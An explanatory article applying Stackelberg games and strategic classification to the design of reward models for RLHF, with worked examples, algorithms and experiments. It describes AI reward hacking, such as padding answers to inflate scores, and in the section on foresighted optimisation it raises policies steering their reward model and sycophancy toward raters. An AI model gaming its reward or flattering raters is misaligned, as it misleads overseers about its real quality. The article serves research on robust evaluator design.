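# Designing an AI evaluator as a Stackelberg leader: what strategic classification teaches about reward signals that a policy will game

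## The evaluator commits and the policy responds

Developers usually finish training an AI language model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The evaluator assigns the scores. It can be a human rater, a second model trained to imitate human raters, a grader working from a rubric, or a script that runs tests on code. The policy is the model being trained. Because the policy adapts to the scoring rule, training tends to magnify any flaw in the rule. Game theorists usually model this order of events as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a course of action and a second observes the commitment and responds. Since the 2010s, a branch of machine learning called strategic classification has used Stackelberg games to design rules for judging people who know how they will be judged. Many of its findings are relevant to the design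 of AI evaluators.

### Reward training

The policy π receives a prompt x and produces a response y with probability π(y|x). Training changes these probabilities. The evaluator's scoring rule s assigns each response a number, s(x, y).

Human raters are too slow and expensive to score every response that training generates, so developers often use a reward model instead. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit the reward model to many such choices. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater prefers response y₁ to response y₂ with probability 1/(1 + exp(s(x, y₂) − s(x, y₁))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if y₁ scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training a policy against the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

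In its standard form, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in a survey of the field, the policy maximises

average score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reward training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses the policy now gives. It is zero when the policy matches the reference and grows as the policy shifts towards responses the reference rarely gave. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. A reward model's scores are least reliable for text unlike anything its raters saw, and the KL penalty discourages the policy from producing such text.

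No scoring rule captures everything a developer wants, so Wang and colleagues distinguish the true objective, which nobody observes directly, from the score, which is a proxy for it. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that score well but serve the true objective worse. The most common case is padding. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), raters find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, so longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred answers in the training data. The reward model then learns to reward length, and the policy's answers grow. Wang and colleagues describe experiments by Singhal and co-workers in which responses lengthened steadily over training, padded with repetition and empty phrases, and in which length accounted for much of the measured gains. Reward models can also favour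 bold type and exclamation marks, two of the biases that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to correct.

A long answer may be better because it contains more, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses school mathematics problems, whose solutions stay correct whether they are short or long. The test set holds incorrect answers, concise correct answers and wordy correct answers averaging 477 words. A reward model may still respond to length elsewhere, but it fails this test if verbosity alone leads it to prefer a wrong answer. This illustrates gaming, a change that raises the score without raising the quality the evaluator cares about. If the score rises because that quality has risen, the change is an improvement.

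### Stackelberg games

In the textbook Stackelberg game, two firms decide how much to produce. A firm that can fix its quantity before its rival moves may earn much more than it would if both chose at once. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows the same advantage in a game small enough to solve by hand. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

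| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players move at once. Up gives the leader more than Down whichever column the follower picks (1 against 0 for Left, 3 against 2 for Right), so the leader plays Up. The follower can work this out, so it plays Left, and each gets 1. Now suppose the leader commits to Down before the follower moves. The follower's best response, meaning its highest-payoff choice given the commitment, is Right, which gives it 1 instead of 0. The leader gets 2 instead of 1 by committing to a row it would never choose in simultaneous play.

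This works only if the commitment is binding. If the leader merely announces Down, it will want to switch to Up once the follower has settled on Right. The follower foresees this and plays Left anyway. The follower also has to see the commitment before choosing.

A leader can do even better by committing to a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities over its rows. If it puts 49% on Up and 51% on Down, the follower still prefers Right (an average of 0.51 against 0.49), and the leader averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. The leader's average approaches 2.5 as the split approaches even. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy never does worse than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, restates the result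 and adds that in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the order of moves doesn't change what the leader can secure.

At an exactly even split the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 if the follower chooses Right but only 0.5 if it chooses Left. Under the optimistic convention the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the outcome is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. Under the pessimistic convention it breaks them against the leader, and the equilibrium is called weak. For almost all payoff tables the leader's best value is the same under both conventions, because the leader can move slightly off the tie and lose almost nothing, as the 49–51 split does here. However, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that if payoffs are drawn at random, then with probability one the optimistic optimum is either a single pure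 action or a mixture at which the follower has another equally good reply that hurts the leader. A leader very close to such a tie is also vulnerable if the follower optimises imperfectly. Training is an imperfect optimiser, so an evaluator's designer seems to have good reason to lean towards the pessimistic convention.

### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with school admissions. Studies have found that pupils' success correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' household, so a school might use that number to decide whom to admit. But books are fairly cheap, and parents who know that the number matters can buy books that nobody reads. The number then goes up although the child is no better prepared, and the correlation no longer holds. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good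 measure once people aim at it.

The formal game has a leader called Jury and a follower called Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Contestant starts with attributes x, can change them to y at a manipulation cost c(x, y), and picks the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a contestant who would be rejected changes attributes only if that can secure acceptance for less than 2. If each extra hundred books costs 1 and the school admits households with at least 300, every household that starts with more than 100 will get in. Jury's payoff is the share of contestants it classifies correctly by their original attributes. A Jury that anticipates these changes can publish a different rule, and for certain kinds of cost Hardt and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one close to the best possible.

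Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, had developed a close forerunner for spam filtering. An email provider commits to a filter and senders rewrite their messages in response, so later mail no longer resembles the mail the provider trained on. Earlier work had often assumed that the sender's interests were exactly opposed to the provider's. Brückner and Scheffer thought this too pessimistic, because a fraudster wants profit and gains nothing from the provider's errors as such. Models with simultaneous moves break down if senders can probe the filter before writing. The Stackelberg version assumes that the sender knows the filter completely, and it penalizes the sender for the distance between old and new messages. When several replies are equally good for the sender, the provider prepares for the one that is worst for itself.

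*Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves, for large datasets, a version of the game in which the leader makes numerical predictions and must anticipate the follower's response. The leader publishes a list of weights w and predicts w·x for someone with features x. The follower wants the prediction to be z and chooses altered features x̂ to minimise (w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖², where γ sets the penalty for changing features. The resulting prediction is (w·x + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ, which is a weighted average of the prediction from the original features and the one the follower wants. If the original features give a prediction of 4, the follower wants 10 and α is 1, the leader will predict 7. Larger weights or a smaller γ move the prediction closer to 10, so the leader's choice of weights partly determines how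 much manipulation it meets.

### The evaluator's problem

The same structure, with a policy in the follower's place, gives the evaluator's problem as one optimisation nested inside another:

choose s to maximise E[q(x, y)], with x drawn from D and y from π_s,

where π_s is the policy π that maximises E[s(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E stands for an average, D is the distribution of prompts, and q(x, y) is the true quality of a response, which the evaluator cares about but cannot observe directly. The leader commits to the scoring rule s. The second line is the follower's best response to s, with the KL penalty as the manipulation cost. Garrido-Merchán describes RLHF this way, with whoever selects the reward model and β as the leader and the policy optimiser as the follower, though which side leads in practice is open to dispute. Reward hacking is then an ordinary best response to a misspecified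 commitment, like that of a contractor who might maximise what a badly written contract pays for.

Unlike in the school admissions example, real improvement in the policy counts in the evaluator's favour. Hardt and colleagues judge Jury by the contestant's attributes before the change, whereas q applies to the response the trained policy gives.

The scoring rule s appears in the first line only through π_s. Garrido-Merchán explains that, in general, a change in the leader's move affects the leader's payoff both directly and by changing what the follower does. For the evaluator there is no direct effect, because a score changes the quality of responses only once the policy is trained on it.

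A developer who fits a reward model to past judgements instead minimises its errors on comparisons between responses that an earlier policy produced, so π_s does not enter the calculation. Performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they are later applied to, describes this problem in terms of distributions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the choice of model weights as the leader's action and the resulting data distribution as the follower's response. Accuracy on the old distribution may not carry over to the new one.

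An invented example shows how much the two aims can differ. For some prompt, the reference policy gives a thin answer of 100 words 50% of the time (quality 0), a full answer of 300 words 49.9% of the time (quality 1) and a padded answer of 900 words 0.1% of the time (quality −1). Rule A gives one point per 100 words. Rule B does the same, but gives no points for words beyond the first 300. Among past pairs of answers of different kinds, each rule scores the better answer higher 99.6% of the time. The rules disagree only when a full answer is paired with a padded one, which happens in about one pair in 500.

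The policy's best response to a score with a KL penalty is to multiply each response's reference probability by exp(score/β), then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. Average quality is 0.50 before training and afterwards depends on the rule and on β.

| β | Padded answers under rule A | Average quality under rule A | Average quality under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
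| 1 | 42% | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | over 99% | −0.99 | 0.98 |

With a heavy penalty, even rule A helps, because longer answers tend to have more content among those the reference policy commonly gives. As the penalty falls, the policy under rule A shifts to an answer that past raters almost never saw. Rule B gives full and padded answers the same score, so under the penalty full answers stay 499 times as common as padded ones.

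Real reward models show a milder form of the same gap. Wang and colleagues report that reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring beat models that give only an answer on held-out judgements. That advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once a policy trains against them.

A designer also cannot simply remove whatever feature the policy might exploit. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites results from Bu and colleagues on two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. But both methods lowered overall agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. Designers can rarely solve the nested problem exactly, either. Brückner and Scheffer note that two-level problems of this kind are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, which means that no known method solves all of them in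 reasonable time as they grow. The evaluator's designer also sees q only through a limited number of judgements, nearly all of them about responses that the policy gave before it adapted.

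## Establishing who moves first in training

In iterative RLHF, developers collect judgements of the policy's newer responses and retrain the reward model on them, which gives it data on responses that the previous version was not trained on. But if the reward model changes whenever the policy does, the evaluator has not really committed to a scoring rule, so it is less clear that the evaluator leads. A designer needs to work out which side is responding to the other before applying any result about leaders and followers.

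### Update speed and the order of play

Studies of strategic classification usually assume that the decision-maker leads and that people respond to each new classifier immediately. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) instead lets both sides learn over time, and finds that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. It calls a decision-maker proactive if it updates more slowly than the people it judges, and reactive if it updates faster.

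Zrnic and colleagues use a spam filter as their running example. If the provider leaves a filter in place for many months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. If the provider instead retrains every couple of hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, beating the current filter gains spammers little, because the week's clicks depend on how the provider retrains once the message is in circulation. Spammers then do best by choosing messages that lead to a favourable new filter, which makes the spammers the leaders. For a similar case, Zrnic and colleagues cite Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed ride-sharing drivers logging off together, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

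In the formal model, the slower player updates once at the start of each round, and then the faster player updates a fixed number of times. If that number is large, the faster player gets close to its best response before the slower player moves again. A proactive decision-maker, which is the slower player, can therefore reach the Stackelberg equilibrium in which it leads, while a reactive one ends up in the equilibrium in which the people it judges lead.

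To lead, a player has to update more slowly than the other and learn from what happens after the faster player has responded. A proactive, or slow-moving, decision-maker can do this by trying slightly altered classifiers, waiting for the agents to respond and moving towards the alterations that worked better. For slow-moving agents, Zrnic and colleagues assume "no regret", meaning that over time the agents' average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, counting the decision-maker's reaction to that choice.

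Giving up the lead can even help the decision-maker. In one of their examples, the decision-maker predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can shift their features to raise the prediction but can't change the outcome. If the true weights have length 1 and everyone shifts by a distance m in the most helpful direction, the best-fitting weights shrink by a factor of 1 + m². The shift then raises predictions by m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1. If people can shift by up to 2, their formulas give these results:

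| | Shift | Rise in predictions | Decision-maker's added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decision-maker leads** | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **People lead** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker moves first, people take its weights as fixed and shift their features as far as they can. If people move first instead, they hold back, because a larger shift would make the decision-maker discount those features too heavily.

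It would be risky to conclude from this that an AI evaluator should move second. The regression has no constant term, and adding one could absorb a shift that everyone makes. The decision-maker also cares only about accurate predictions, whereas the evaluator's designer wants good responses. In simulations with logistic regression, both sides did better in some settings when people moved first, but the advantage disappeared when people could shift their features only a little.

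### Applying the test to a training run

If developers freeze the reward model and train the policy until its score levels off, the evaluator leads. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights and an immutable reward model as the machine-learning counterparts of a credible commitment. A test script or written rubric is also a commitment as long as nobody edits it during the run.

The order reverses if, after every small change in the policy, developers retrain the reward model until it fits the new data. The policy is then the slower player, so it leads. If both change at similar rates, neither clearly leads. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is a simultaneous game with a different solution, and so treats the difference in speed as a modelling decision rather than an implementation detail.

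Counting updates is only a rough guide, because one step of policy training may matter much more or less than one step of reward-model training. Freezing one model while the other keeps training is probably a better test. If the reward model is frozen and the policy's score keeps climbing well past when developers would normally retrain the reward model, the policy would not have finished responding by then. Similarly, the reward model had not finished responding to the policy if its error keeps falling while the policy is frozen.

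Where the policy starts after each change to the scoring rule also matters. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a follower that continues from its previous position needs only a fixed number of updates per round for the leader to learn at the usual rate. If the follower instead starts each round from an arbitrary position, a fixed number is no longer enough, and the leader's extra losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Nobody has shown that language-model training meets these conditions. Still, a developer who restarts from the reference policy after each change should probably train longer before treating the result as a best response.

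### How published formulations assign the roles

Researchers who model RLHF as a Stackelberg game disagree about who leads. Garrido-Merchán makes the designer the leader. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) take a similar approach in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, where the leader designs a reward so that the policy that maximises it behaves as the leader wants. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) make the policy the leader in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. They also describe two earlier algorithms, PARL by Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) and STA-RLHF by Makar-Limanov and colleagues (2024), which assign the roles of leader and follower in opposite ways. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same terms for a game between two policies.

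| Formulation | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Garrido-Merchán | Designer who selects the reward model and β | Policy optimiser |
| PARL | Reward model | Policy |
| Shen and colleagues | Designer of the reward | Policy |
| STA-RLHF | Policy | Reward model |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Policy | Reward model |
| Pásztor and colleagues | Policy that writes a response | Policy that sees the response and writes an alternative |

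Some of the disagreement comes from studying different procedures. Garrido-Merchán describes a policy trained against a reward model that someone has already chosen, while Gauthier and colleagues describe a reward model trained close to convergence between policy updates. Judged by update speed, each is right about its own case. But PARL also addresses iterative RLHF, so the choice of procedure doesn't explain all of the disagreement. PARL also differs from Gauthier and colleagues' game in the information used to update the reward model. Its update accounts for how the policy will respond, as a leader's should, while theirs simply fits the reward model to the latest data.

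Even then, the designer commits to some things, such as the retraining schedule, the instructions to raters and the value of β. If these stay fixed for the whole run, the designer leads by setting them, although the reward model follows the policy.

The game of Pásztor and colleagues offers little direct help with designing a scoring rule, because the evaluator isn't a player. The rules include a preference function, which gives the probability that raters prefer the leader's response to the follower's alternative. The leader tries to raise this probability and the follower tries to lower it. Because the follower sees the actual response and not just the leader's probabilities, the leader gains nothing by randomising, unlike the leader who mixed Up and Down in 49–51 proportions. The method suits cyclic preferences. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A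 and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A, which no single score per answer can represent.

### The policy's effect on the next reward model

Gauthier and colleagues work out what a policy in the leader's position would have to take into account. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. J(θ, φ) is the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, and L(θ, φ) is the reward model's loss on responses from the current policy. Retraining chooses φ*(θ), the parameters that minimise L. The leader's objective is therefore F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), and by the chain rule

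dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ)

The standard term, ∂J/∂θ, is the usual policy gradient, which makes responses more likely if the current reward model scores them highly. The other term is the steering term. It measures how a change in the policy would alter the next reward model, and how that would alter the policy's score. To find dφ*/dθ, they use the fact that L has zero slope in φ at its minimum. When the policy changes, φ* has to move to keep the slope at zero, which gives

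dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)

The reward model therefore moves further when the policy's new responses pull harder on its parameters, and less far when its loss curves steeply.

Adding the steering term is equivalent to changing the reward for each response. The new reward is the score plus a bonus or charge for how the response, once in the training data, would shift the scores of everything the policy now produces. Computing this exactly is impractical for a large model. Gauthier and colleagues simplify it by ignoring the curvature and looking only at how training on a response changes that response's own score. If r is the score and U the true quality, and the reward model minimises squared error, the adjustment becomes

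−γ (r − U) ‖∂r/∂φ‖²

where γ sets its strength. Overrated responses lose points and underrated ones gain them. Suppose one response scores 6 but is worth 2, another scores 5 and is worth 5, and γ‖∂r/∂φ‖² is 0.5 for both. Standard training favours the first response. After the adjustment it has 4 points and the accurately scored response still has 5.

Standard algorithms use only the standard term. They score the policy with the current reward model, so training doesn't account for how retraining will change that score. The slow-moving spammers, by contrast, learn from their clicks after the filter has reacted. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure in standard algorithms alignment collapse. The policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses entrenches the errors or leaves new ones for the policy to exploit.

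A proof in a simple case shows that accurate new judgements can entrench an error. The reward model scores an action y as w·y, and the policy's best response under a quadratic penalty is w/β, which points in the same direction as the weights w. Retraining on that action can lengthen or shorten w but can't turn it, because the new judgements, though correct, all concern the one direction that the policy already favours. If w initially points slightly away from the best action, it always will. Under some conditions on the step sizes, the policy also settles beyond the best point on the line along w.

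The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, puts a simplified steering term back into the policy's objective. The "relaxed" version uses the adjustment above, which requires knowing U. The "lookahead" version estimates that adjustment from how a response's score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If the score fell, the reward model was probably overrating the response.

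This kind of foresight can be harmful. F is still the reward model's score, so a policy that maximised it exactly would also gain from responses that train the reward model to overrate other responses. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, or telling raters what they want to hear, could be an optimal strategy for a policy able to steer the reward model. The relaxed version avoids the problem mostly because it compares each score with the truth.

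### The experiments

In the first toy experiment, an action has 50 dimensions. Three align with true quality, and the other 47 are noise that the policy can use to inflate its score. True quality has a sharp peak of height 10, which a linear reward model can't reproduce. Over 300 rounds, the standard policy drifted into the noise dimensions, and its score stayed high while true quality fell. With the relaxed correction, the policy ended close to the peak.

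The second uses 10 dimensions, 4,000 rounds and a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. Under standard training, the policy approached the peak and then moved away, while the corrected policy converged. Gauthier and colleagues also found that they could largely eliminate the collapse more simply, by widening both layers to 256 units or by keeping every past judgement, about 20,000 by the end of the run. Keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help. A developer who suspects alignment collapse should probably try a larger reward model and a full data history first.

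The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and trained it on 500 prompts. The policy wrote eight candidate responses to each prompt, the algorithm picked the one with the highest score (corrected or uncorrected), and training made that response more likely. A frozen copy of the same model stood in for human raters. After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

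| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed correction against lookahead correction | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63% figure is hard to interpret. Unlike standard training, the relaxed correction uses the stand-in rater to choose among candidates, so it relies on information that a real developer would lack. The stand-in also rates a response by its probability under the original Llama model. Favouring probable responses may keep the policy close to where it started, as a KL penalty would, and the reported comparisons don't include the untrained model. Some of the wins may also come from caution, since the relaxed policy declines to answer in several of the published examples.

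The lookahead correction is the fairer test, and its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The result also comes from a single training run.

The timing in these experiments doesn't quite match the theory either. In the theory, the reward model settles between policy updates. In the linear experiment, the policy and the reward model each take one step per round, and in the Llama experiment both update once every four prompts. This timing is closer to simultaneous play than to a game in which the policy leads.

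### The assumption of a strongly convex loss

The formula for dφ*/dθ requires L to be strongly convex in φ, which means that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. The reward model then has exactly one best set of parameters, and that set moves smoothly as the policy changes. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape because, for example, swapping two hidden units gives different parameters with the same loss.

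Gauthier and colleagues checked the assumption in their small neural network by measuring the curvature at 81 points during training. At every point, the loss curved downwards in at least one direction. They also found that the corrections computed with the full curvature formula and the simplified one pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This agreement is only partly reassuring about the simplification because, where the loss curves downwards, the reward model isn't at a minimum and the full formula no longer describes how retraining would move it. A more direct check would be to retrain the reward model with and without a batch of responses and compare the scores.

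The Llama experiment largely avoids this issue because it trains only the final linear layer of the reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in that layer's weights, and a standard regularisation term would make it strongly convex. The result may therefore not hold for a developer who trains the whole network.

Methods of this type still need the follower's problem to be well behaved when the roles are reversed. Shen and colleagues note that PARL assumes the policy's problem is strongly convex, although the return in reinforcement learning is known to be non-convex. To avoid differentiating the follower's response, they add a penalty to the leader's objective for how far the policy is from optimal, then update the leader and the policy together.

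### Whether a trained policy best-responds

These models all treat the policy as a player with a payoff, which may seem to give it motives it doesn't have. Alex Turner made a well-known version of this objection in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded output, which doesn't imply that the trained model represents reward or tries to get it.

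This seems right about models, but the Stackelberg analysis does not require the motive. Training against a reward model that favours long answers makes answers longer, whether or not anything inside the policy represents length or scores. The analysis only needs training to end near the policy that maximises the penalised score, as if the policy had chosen it. Similarly, Zrnic and colleagues mostly avoid assuming that people follow any particular optimisation procedure, and rely on how well people do in the long run.

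The as-if argument applies only to the training prompts, and only while the scoring rule is in force. Two policies with the same training score could behave quite differently on unfamiliar prompts or once scoring stops, and the model's learned aims would matter in those cases. They could also matter during training if a model could reason about how developers will retrain the evaluator, a possibility that affects how to test an evaluator.

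Even on the training prompts, the policy only approximates its best response to the evaluator. This is partly by design, since a KL penalty keeps some probability on lower-scoring outputs. Game theorists call it quantal response when players choose better options more often but not always, and Garrido-Merchán matches it to reinforcement-learning methods that reward randomness. Sampling and imperfect optimisation also make the response less exact. Zrnic and colleagues show that if the leader's loss changes smoothly with the follower's behaviour, the extra loss from an imperfect follower grows at most in proportion to the follower's distance from its best response.

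Limited exploration is a bigger problem, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy actually samples. Suppose the reference policy produces an exploit once in a billion responses, the exploit scores 14 points more than anything else, and β is 0.5. The exact best-response policy would produce the exploit more than 99.9% of the time. Yet a training run that samples four million responses has only about a 1 in 250 chance of producing it even once, unless training on other responses makes it more likely. Padding is easier to find, because an answer can grow one sentence at a time and score slightly better at each step.

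A training run with no visible gaming is weak evidence that a scoring rule is sound, since the policy may not have found the responses that would exploit it. A longer run, or one that starts from a policy already shown the suspected exploit, would bring the policy closer to its best response to the rule.

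## How to build a classifier that survives gaming

An evaluator that moves first can choose its scoring rule with the follower's response in mind. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this for rules that only accept or reject. Under certain assumptions about how hard attributes are to change, the best rule ranks cases by how hard they would be to fake and sets a higher bar than ungamed data would suggest. The method assumes that a person's true quality stays fixed while their attributes change, which may not hold for a trained policy.

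### Payoffs and the strategic maximum

In the full version of the school admissions game, D is a probability distribution over a population X, and the target classifier h gives each person's correct label. Once Jury has published f, someone with original attributes x changes them to Δ(x). The payoffs are

Jury: Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

Contestant: E[f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))]

The Contestant's payoff is 1 − c(x, y) for moving from attributes x to accepted attributes y, and −1 for staying rejected, so a rejected person will move whenever the cost c(x, y) is below 2. At a cost of exactly 2 the payoffs are equal, and Hardt and colleagues assume that the person stays. The number 2 only sets the units, so if acceptance is worth 500 euros to someone, one unit of cost is 250 euros.

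The strategic maximum is the highest payoff that any classifier can earn once Contestant has responded to it:

OPT = max over f of Pr[h(x) = f(Δ(x))]

OPT can be well below 100%, even for a Jury that knows h and D perfectly. If everyone is willing to make any move to be accepted, Jury can only accept everybody or nobody. If half the people are qualified, OPT is then 50%.

In practice Jury doesn't know h or D. It has only the cost function and m labelled examples. Hardt and colleagues call a learning algorithm strategy-robust if, given enough examples, it returns a classifier with a payoff of at least OPT − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The designer chooses ε and δ. OPT is the best payoff possible under gaming, so the classifier it returns may still make many mistakes.

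### Why one threshold is enough

The main result concerns separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

Here c₂ depends only on the destination and c₁ only on the start, and the two are often the same function. If a household goes from 50 books to 100, its cost is the price of the extra 50, however it got the first 50. Hardt and colleagues also require every value of c₁ to be a possible value of c₂, so that everyone has at least one option that costs nothing.

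Suppose Jury publishes some classifier f, however intricate. Let s be the lowest value of c₂ among all the attributes that f accepts. Since only c₂(y) depends on the destination, the cheapest way in is the same for everybody, wherever they start. Person x therefore ends up accepted exactly when s − c₁(x) < 2, or

c₁(x) > s − 2

No other detail of f affects who is accepted. Jury could replace f with a rule that accepts every y with c₂(y) ≥ s, and the same people would end up accepted. So for any classifier, some threshold on c₂ does just as well.

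In the linear case, c(x, y) = max{0, α·(y − x)} for a list of weights α, so c is zero for any move at right angles to α. People can use such moves to reach wherever a boundary is easiest to cross, so Jury gains nothing from a boundary that isn't perpendicular to α. Jury only has to choose how far along α to put the boundary.

### Algorithm 1

The algorithm finds the threshold from labelled examples x₁, …, xₘ.

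1. For each example, compute tᵢ = c₁(xᵢ).
2. Let sᵢ be the largest value of c₂ between tᵢ and tᵢ + 2, which is the highest threshold that this person might still pay to reach. If there is no such value, set sᵢ = ∞. Add ∞ as a further candidate, since it rejects everyone.
3. For each candidate s, compute the share of examples that it would misclassify after gaming:

   err(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ 1{h(xⱼ) ≠ c₁[s − 2](xⱼ)}

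   where c₁[s − 2](x) is +1 if c₁(x) ≥ s − 2 and −1 otherwise.
4. Take the candidate with the lowest error and publish the rule that accepts y when c₂(y) ≥ s.

The published rule uses the threshold s, but the error calculation uses s − 2, because everyone within 2 below the threshold will raise their scores to reach it. The m + 1 candidate thresholds are enough, since the error changes only when a sampled person's classification changes.

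Step 3 counts a person whose cost is exactly 2 as accepted, although that person would not move. Hardt and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that no cost is exactly 2. But if c₂ can take any value, step 2 produces thresholds that cost someone exactly 2 to reach, so a designer should publish a slightly lower threshold.

For a single target h, the guarantee holds if

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

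Coming within 10 percentage points of OPT with 95% confidence takes about 400,000 examples. That is a worst-case figure for estimating one number, and far fewer examples would probably be enough.

A school might reuse the same data for several targets, first to predict academic success and later to find good student-athletes. To cover a class H of targets at once, Hardt and colleagues add a term R_m(H) to the left-hand side. This term is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well classifiers in H can fit random labels on m examples. It is larger for richer classes, so the guarantee requires more data for them.

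For some targets, finding a good classifier takes an impractical amount of computing even with plenty of data. Algorithm 1 still works on these targets because it only counts disagreements with the labels and doesn't try to learn h. Whatever pattern h follows, the people finally accepted are always those above some cut-off in c₁, so Jury only has to estimate one number. Once people respond, no classifier can reproduce any finer pattern in h, and OPT already accounts for that loss. The guarantee is therefore easiest to meet where gaming has destroyed the most information.

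### An example with six people

Suppose six people have cost scores of 0, 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6 and 7.5, and the top three are truly qualified. Anyone can imitate a person with a higher score at a cost equal to the difference between their scores, so c₁ and c₂ both equal the score.

| Score | Qualified? | Threshold at 4.5 | Threshold at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1.5 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
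| 3 | No | Pays 1.5, accepted | Rejected |
| 4.5 | Yes | Accepted | Pays 1.5, accepted |
| 6 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| 7.5 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |

A Jury that ignored gaming would put the threshold at 4.5, which separates the two groups perfectly in the original data. But the person at 3 would then move up 1.5 and get in. With the threshold at 6, that person would have to move up 3, which is too far to be worthwhile, and so stays out. The qualified person at 4.5 moves up 1.5 and gets in, and all six verdicts are correct.

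Algorithm 1 reaches the same answer. Its candidates 1.5, 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5 and ∞ misclassify 3, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 3 people respectively.

Jury's payoff doesn't include the cost of 1.5 that a qualified person now has to bear. If scores between those of the six were possible, every threshold from just above 5 to just below 6.5 would classify everyone correctly, and the cost to the person at 4.5 would range from about 0.5 to almost 2. Algorithm 1 sets the threshold at the top of its range, because step 2 takes the largest value each person can reach. A designer who wants to spare qualified people could set it at the bottom without making more errors on these six, but this would leave less margin if the costs turn out to be wrong.

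The classifier could also use a keyword, which applicants can add at no cost. In past data, every qualified applicant used it and no unqualified applicant did, so the keyword alone classifies all six correctly. Once the classifier rewards the keyword, all six use it, and a rule based on it gets only three right. Requiring the keyword as well as a score of 6 changes nothing, because everyone who can reach 6 can also add the keyword. The keyword doesn't affect the cost c₂, so a threshold on c₂ ignores it.

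In this case the score sorts people correctly, so Jury doesn't need the keyword. If instead the person at 3 were qualified and the person at 4.5 were not, the keyword would still identify the qualified people perfectly in past data. But any rule that lets in the person at 3 also lets in the person at 4.5, so at least one verdict must be wrong and OPT falls to five out of six. Ignoring the keyword hurts Jury only if Jury was wrong to assume that faking it takes no effort.

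### Several ways of making the same change

Separable costs leave out many situations. An applicant might improve a record by paying for coaching or by practicing, and will choose whichever has the lower cost. Hardt and colleagues model this as the minimum of k separable costs, each of the form b(x, y) = max{0, b₂(y) − b₁(x)}.

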